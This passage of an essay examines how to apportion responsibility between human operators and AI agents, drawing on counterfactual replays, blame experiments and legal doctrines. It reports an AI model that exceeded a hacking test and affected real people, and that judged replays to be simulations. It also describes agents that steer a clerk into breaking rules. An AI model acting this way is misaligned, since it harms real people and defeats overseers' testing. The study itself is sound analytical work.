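Courts often begin by asking a simpler question, whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Here, replacing the person lowers the rate by 52 points, and replacing the agent lowers it by 50. The two reductions add up to 102 points, although there are only 58 to explain, because each includes the whole interaction effect. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes the same double counting when two steps of an agent's run cause a failure only in combination.

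The but-for test fails in the opposite direction when either party would have been enough. Suppose the clerk would have skipped the certificate with any agent, and the agent would have talked any clerk into skipping it. Harm then occurs in 60% of runs with either of them and 2% with neither. Replacing one party changes nothing, so each can say that the harm would have happened anyway. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this pattern attribution laundering. To expose it, they compare the effect of removing everyone with the sum of the effects of removing each party alone:

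ρ = (effect of removing all − sum of separate effects) / effect of removing all

Replacing each party in turn, instead of removing it, gives ρ = (58 − 0) / 58 = 1 in this case, which indicates that each party looks harmless only because the other was there. In the original example, ρ is (58 − 102) / 58, or about −0.76, because replacing either party would have prevented most of the harm. The Shapley value gives each party 29 points in the redundant case, so it still assigns responsibility to both. Nobody has yet tested ρ on cases with known answers.

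The results also depend on the choice of reference. If most clerks in the office approve everything, comparing this clerk with an "ordinary" colleague makes the clerk's contribution look small. Mu and Najib use the strictest alternative, in which everyone else does whatever would best prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have stopped 80% of the time and the second 40%. The method gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that both would have braked and failed to stop. Under this method, the clerk would be compared with a careful colleague and what that colleague could have prevented, however lax the office had become.

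### Why agents are easier to rerun than people

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) reran agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated shop. They restored the exact state before a chosen step, checked that every earlier observation matched the original run, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the original action and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's. This control, a paired placebo, removes improvements that rerunning the agent would have produced without the replacement.

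The control matters because agents often behave differently on a second attempt. Of 143 runs that Canale and Soulis considered, 40 did not repeat their original result in at least four of five reruns. Behavior also varied in a real incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, all five reruns would show nothing wrong 31% of the time, so one clean rerun is poor evidence that an agent was not at fault.

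Rerunning from each step in turn can show when the outcome became settled. But repeating an early step gives every later step another chance to go differently, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a rerun still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. For a bad waiver, that might be the step where the agent read a note in its memory, several steps before it drafted the form.

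Replays of agents have limits too. Even with fixed settings, a hosted model can give different answers to the same input, and its provider may change it without notice. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would withhold any causal claim instead of reporting a meaningless margin of error. An agent may also treat a replay as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the AISI incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes this, because its justifications for the belief were invalid.

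People are much harder to replay, though two of the four combinations can use real ones. Colleagues could handle the same orders with a copy of the clerk's agent and again with a fresh one, which would supply the 8% and the 2%. The 10% requires this clerk, as she was before the episode, working with a different agent. If the employer asks her to repeat the orders now, she will know that someone is checking. The investigator has two substitutes:

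- **Matching** uses orders she handled while the agent was offline, or colleagues with similar experience and workloads. The offline orders may have been easier, and a colleague with no relative among the bidders is a poor match for a clerk who has one.
- **Simulation** uses a language model to play the clerk, so that her side of the conversation can respond when the agent's replies change. But someone has to decide how honest and how trusting the simulated clerk is, which is much of what the investigation is trying to find out.

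An error in this figure would change the result considerably. If the true rate were 30% instead of 10%, the interaction would fall from 44 points to 24, and the Shapley shares would change from 30 and 28 to 40 and 18.

The problem is mildest in laundering, where the clerk may have contributed only a few settings and requests that did not depend on anything the agent said. An investigator can replay those unchanged. In steering, the investigator has to know how the clerk would have responded to different advice. In mutual drift, one different reply in January could change every later message.

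An investigator may therefore end up with a thousand reruns of the agent and a comparison between the clerk and six colleagues. This gives a more precise estimate of the agent's effect than of the clerk's, but doesn't show that the agent's effect was larger, so each figure needs its own margin of error. Sardianos and colleagues set a higher standard for naming a responsible person or company than for claiming that an event caused the harm. They require matching records from independent sources in separate organisations.

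### How people assign blame

Causal shares don't reflect what each party should have known. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based methods tend to blame whoever contributes more to a task. A clerk who handles most of the orders would get most of the blame for errors. In their alternative, an AI system decides routine cases and refers doubtful ones to a person, who is responsible for any mistakes in the referred cases. If the system fails to refer a case that goes wrong, the system and whoever designed the referral rule are responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake. An agent that processed an order without mentioning the missing certificate would fail this standard.

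Ordinary people's judgements follow different patterns. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after contact with a user. Fifty people took part in the first study and about 160 in each of the other four. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to 100. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself.

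| AI agency | What happened | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brown told it to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| Medium | Brown asked it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| High | It chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to break the law. Their judgments did not differ significantly between the case where the AI chose only the method and the case where it also chose the goal. The first case resembles the goal dial in the dice experiments. If a company's managers judge as these participants did, a clerk who keeps her instructions vague can expect to avoid both an incriminating log entry and much of the blame.

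The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When he followed an explicit order to hack the bank, his blame averaged 87 and the AI's 57. When the AI asked only for quick money and he chose the crime, the scores were 94 and 26. An AI that hacked the bank under orders scored 47, compared with Brown's 87, so people judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. These results suggest that a clerk steered by an agent would get most of the blame even if the agent had told her outright to break the rule.

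The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the low-agency story, the developer had learned in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not done enough safety testing.

| Blame when the story includes the developer | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI agency | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium AI agency | 36 | 68 | 82 |

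Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer reduced the user's blame in the medium-agency case from 50 to 36, while the AI's blame did not change significantly. The comparison is flawed because the second study's story said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign and the fourth study's did not. In the first study, which used the medium-agency story without the campaign, Brown's blame averaged 45, and the drop from 45 to 36 could be due to chance (p of about 0.17 by a standard test). The fourth study's story also accused the developer of negligence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merely mentioning the developer.

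Changing how the AI was described had a clearer effect. In the fifth study, the medium-agency story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame averaged 28, compared with 45 in the first study, although he had done the same thing. An incident report that lists every component of an agent could therefore make its operator look less guilty than one that just calls the agent "the AI".

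### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Another set of experiments appears to contradict these findings. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI. Participants divided responsibility between the two members without being told which one had erred.

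In all four studies, people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 48 out of 100 points of responsibility with an AI teammate, compared with 41 with a human one. In the other three studies, the gap was 9 to 14 points. The gap appeared whether people judged themselves or someone else, and for both a filing error and falsified figures.

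Much of the conflict disappears once the designs are compared.

- **The comparison.** Carro and Lagnado compared a human with an AI in the same story. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner. Both patterns can hold at once. In the first team study, people with an AI teammate took more responsibility than people with a human one, yet still gave the AI slightly more than half.
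- **The facts.** The bank-hacking stories state who chose the crime, whereas the loan stories leave the culprit unknown. People without that information may fall back on assumptions about who was in charge.
- **The scale.** On a single slider, every point taken from the AI goes to the human. With separate scales, both can score high. Expressed as a share of the two blame scores, Brown's blame was about 65% when he ordered the hacking and 40% when he did not.
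- **The role.** Brown was a member of the public using a chatbot, while the loan officers were employees with a duty to get decisions right.

Perceived freedom to choose could explain both sets of results. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in their second study. This is weak evidence that perceived autonomy caused the effect, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility. The bank-hacking stories varied the AI's freedom directly, and blame changed with it.

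Whether the facts are known matters most for the clerk. People may blame the agent if a log shows that it chose to skip the certificate, but if the log is missing, they are likely to assume that she was in charge. She then takes the blame for a gap in records that her employer or the provider should have kept. Nyilasy and colleagues warn of such unfair blame, and advise recording what the AI recommended and who had authority to override it.

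All these experiments used invented stories and online participants, who faced no consequences for their answers. The results help predict how a manager or a jury might react, but they cannot show who deserves the blame.

### Four legal doctrines

Criminal and civil law already have ways to deal with people who act through others. The details vary by country, and the rules described here are mainly American.

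Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as having done the act themselves. For example, a poisoner might have a nurse unknowingly give a patient the poison. US federal law applies the same principle to anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A court may not need the doctrine for an AI agent, since it could treat the agent as a tool, like a forged stamp.

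Complicity means intentionally helping or encouraging someone else's crime. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a crime, so the clerk and her agent can't be each other's accomplices. Other people can still be her accomplices, such as a colleague who emails her a prompt for skipping the ownership check and knows what she wants it for.

The doctrine of willful blindness stops people from escaping liability by avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough. The anonymous operator who told the agent MJ Rathbun to respond without asking avoided seeing its replies, but a court would also have to find that the operator thought an attack was likely.

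Under employer liability, a company is legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. An injured outsider can therefore recover damages from the company without proving how the clerk and the agent divided the work.

| Doctrine | Laundering | Steering | Mutual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | Fits well, if a prosecutor can prove what the clerk intended | Applies only if someone, such as a supplier, set the agent up to mislead her | Does not fit, because nobody had a criminal purpose |
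| Complicity | Reaches people who knowingly helped her | Could reach a person who used the agent to encourage her offence | Rarely applies without intent |
| Willful blindness | Applies if she suspected that the agent was inventing bids and switched off the report that would show it | Does not apply if she believed the advice | Applies only if she stopped reading reports because she suspected what was in them |
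| Employer liability | Doubtful if she acted purely for her family's benefit | Likely, because she was trying to do her job | Likely, for the same reason |

Criminal law thus deals best with laundering, provided there is evidence of intent. It offers little guidance on steering and drift, where the practical question is usually who pays.

### Statutes and rulings on AI

Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that an AI system is legally responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but an employer whose agent misleads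 a supplier could expect a similar ruling.

Liability can also extend to the company that supplies the software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to proceed with a discrimination claim on the theory that Workday, whose software screened candidates, had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not its software. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

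The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since ruled out one defence in civil cases. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which the bill added from 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

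The statute does not make anyone automatically liable. A plaintiff in a negligence case, for example, still has to show a lack of ordinary care. Courts will also have to separate a forbidden argument from permitted ones that use the same evidence. If Henry Brown were a real defendant, he couldn't argue that the AI had acted on its own, but he could use the log of its decision to hack the bank to argue that nobody would foresee a hack from a request for quick money.

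Under the statute, the defendant may also point to the fault of another "person or entity". An AI agent is presumably neither, so the 28 points in the replay example can't remain with the agent. A court that used such causal shares would have to decide how much of the agent's share belonged to the clerk, her employer, the developer or nobody.

European law addresses the question less directly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which, as Sardianos and colleagues note, would have helped claimants by presuming causation unless the defendant disproved it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because it compensates only individuals, it could help a worker injured by uncertified lifting gear to claim against the maker of defective software, but not an employer that had lost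 money on a bad contract.

### Making the operator liable in every case

A simple rule would hold the operator liable whenever the pair causes harm, whatever the agent decided. The operator chose to use the agent and could have checked its work, while the agent has no money to pay compensation and nothing to fear from punishment. The rule would also reduce the benefit of laundering, since a vague instruction would no longer protect the person who gave it. Victims wouldn't have to argue about how much of the harm each party caused, which depends on records they don't have and on replaying the person's decisions, which nobody can do properly.

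The strongest objection to this rule is that the agent may have steered the operator. The clerk who signed twelve waivers would be liable for acting on advice from an agent her employer chose, perhaps after an update she didn't know about. She may also be the party least able to prevent the next case. In the replay example, a better agent would lower this clerk's rate of harm from 60% to 10%, and the provider could make the same improvement for every other user. If operators are always liable, the provider benefits from making that improvement only when customers choose a safer product. The rule could also encourage concealment, because a clerk who will be liable whatever the log shows has less reason to report that her agent is giving bad advice.

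Punishing people under the rule raises a separate problem, because crimes of dishonesty normally require a dishonest state of mind. Automatic guilt would treat the misled clerk like the clerk who rigged a tender for her brother-in-law. Even a supporter of the rule could sensibly limit it to compensation.

Much of the case for the rule is stronger for the employer than for the clerk. The employer usually selects the agent, sets the limits on its use, keeps the profits and can buy insurance. It could compensate the victim first and then seek a contribution from the provider or a dishonest clerk. California already follows part of this approach, since a victim there can often recover all economic losses from any one of several parties at fault. If the employer paid first, counterfactual replay would matter mainly in its later dispute with the provider, since the two hold most of the records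 and can afford the reruns. Even in that dispute, the contract may matter more than the causal shares, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability.
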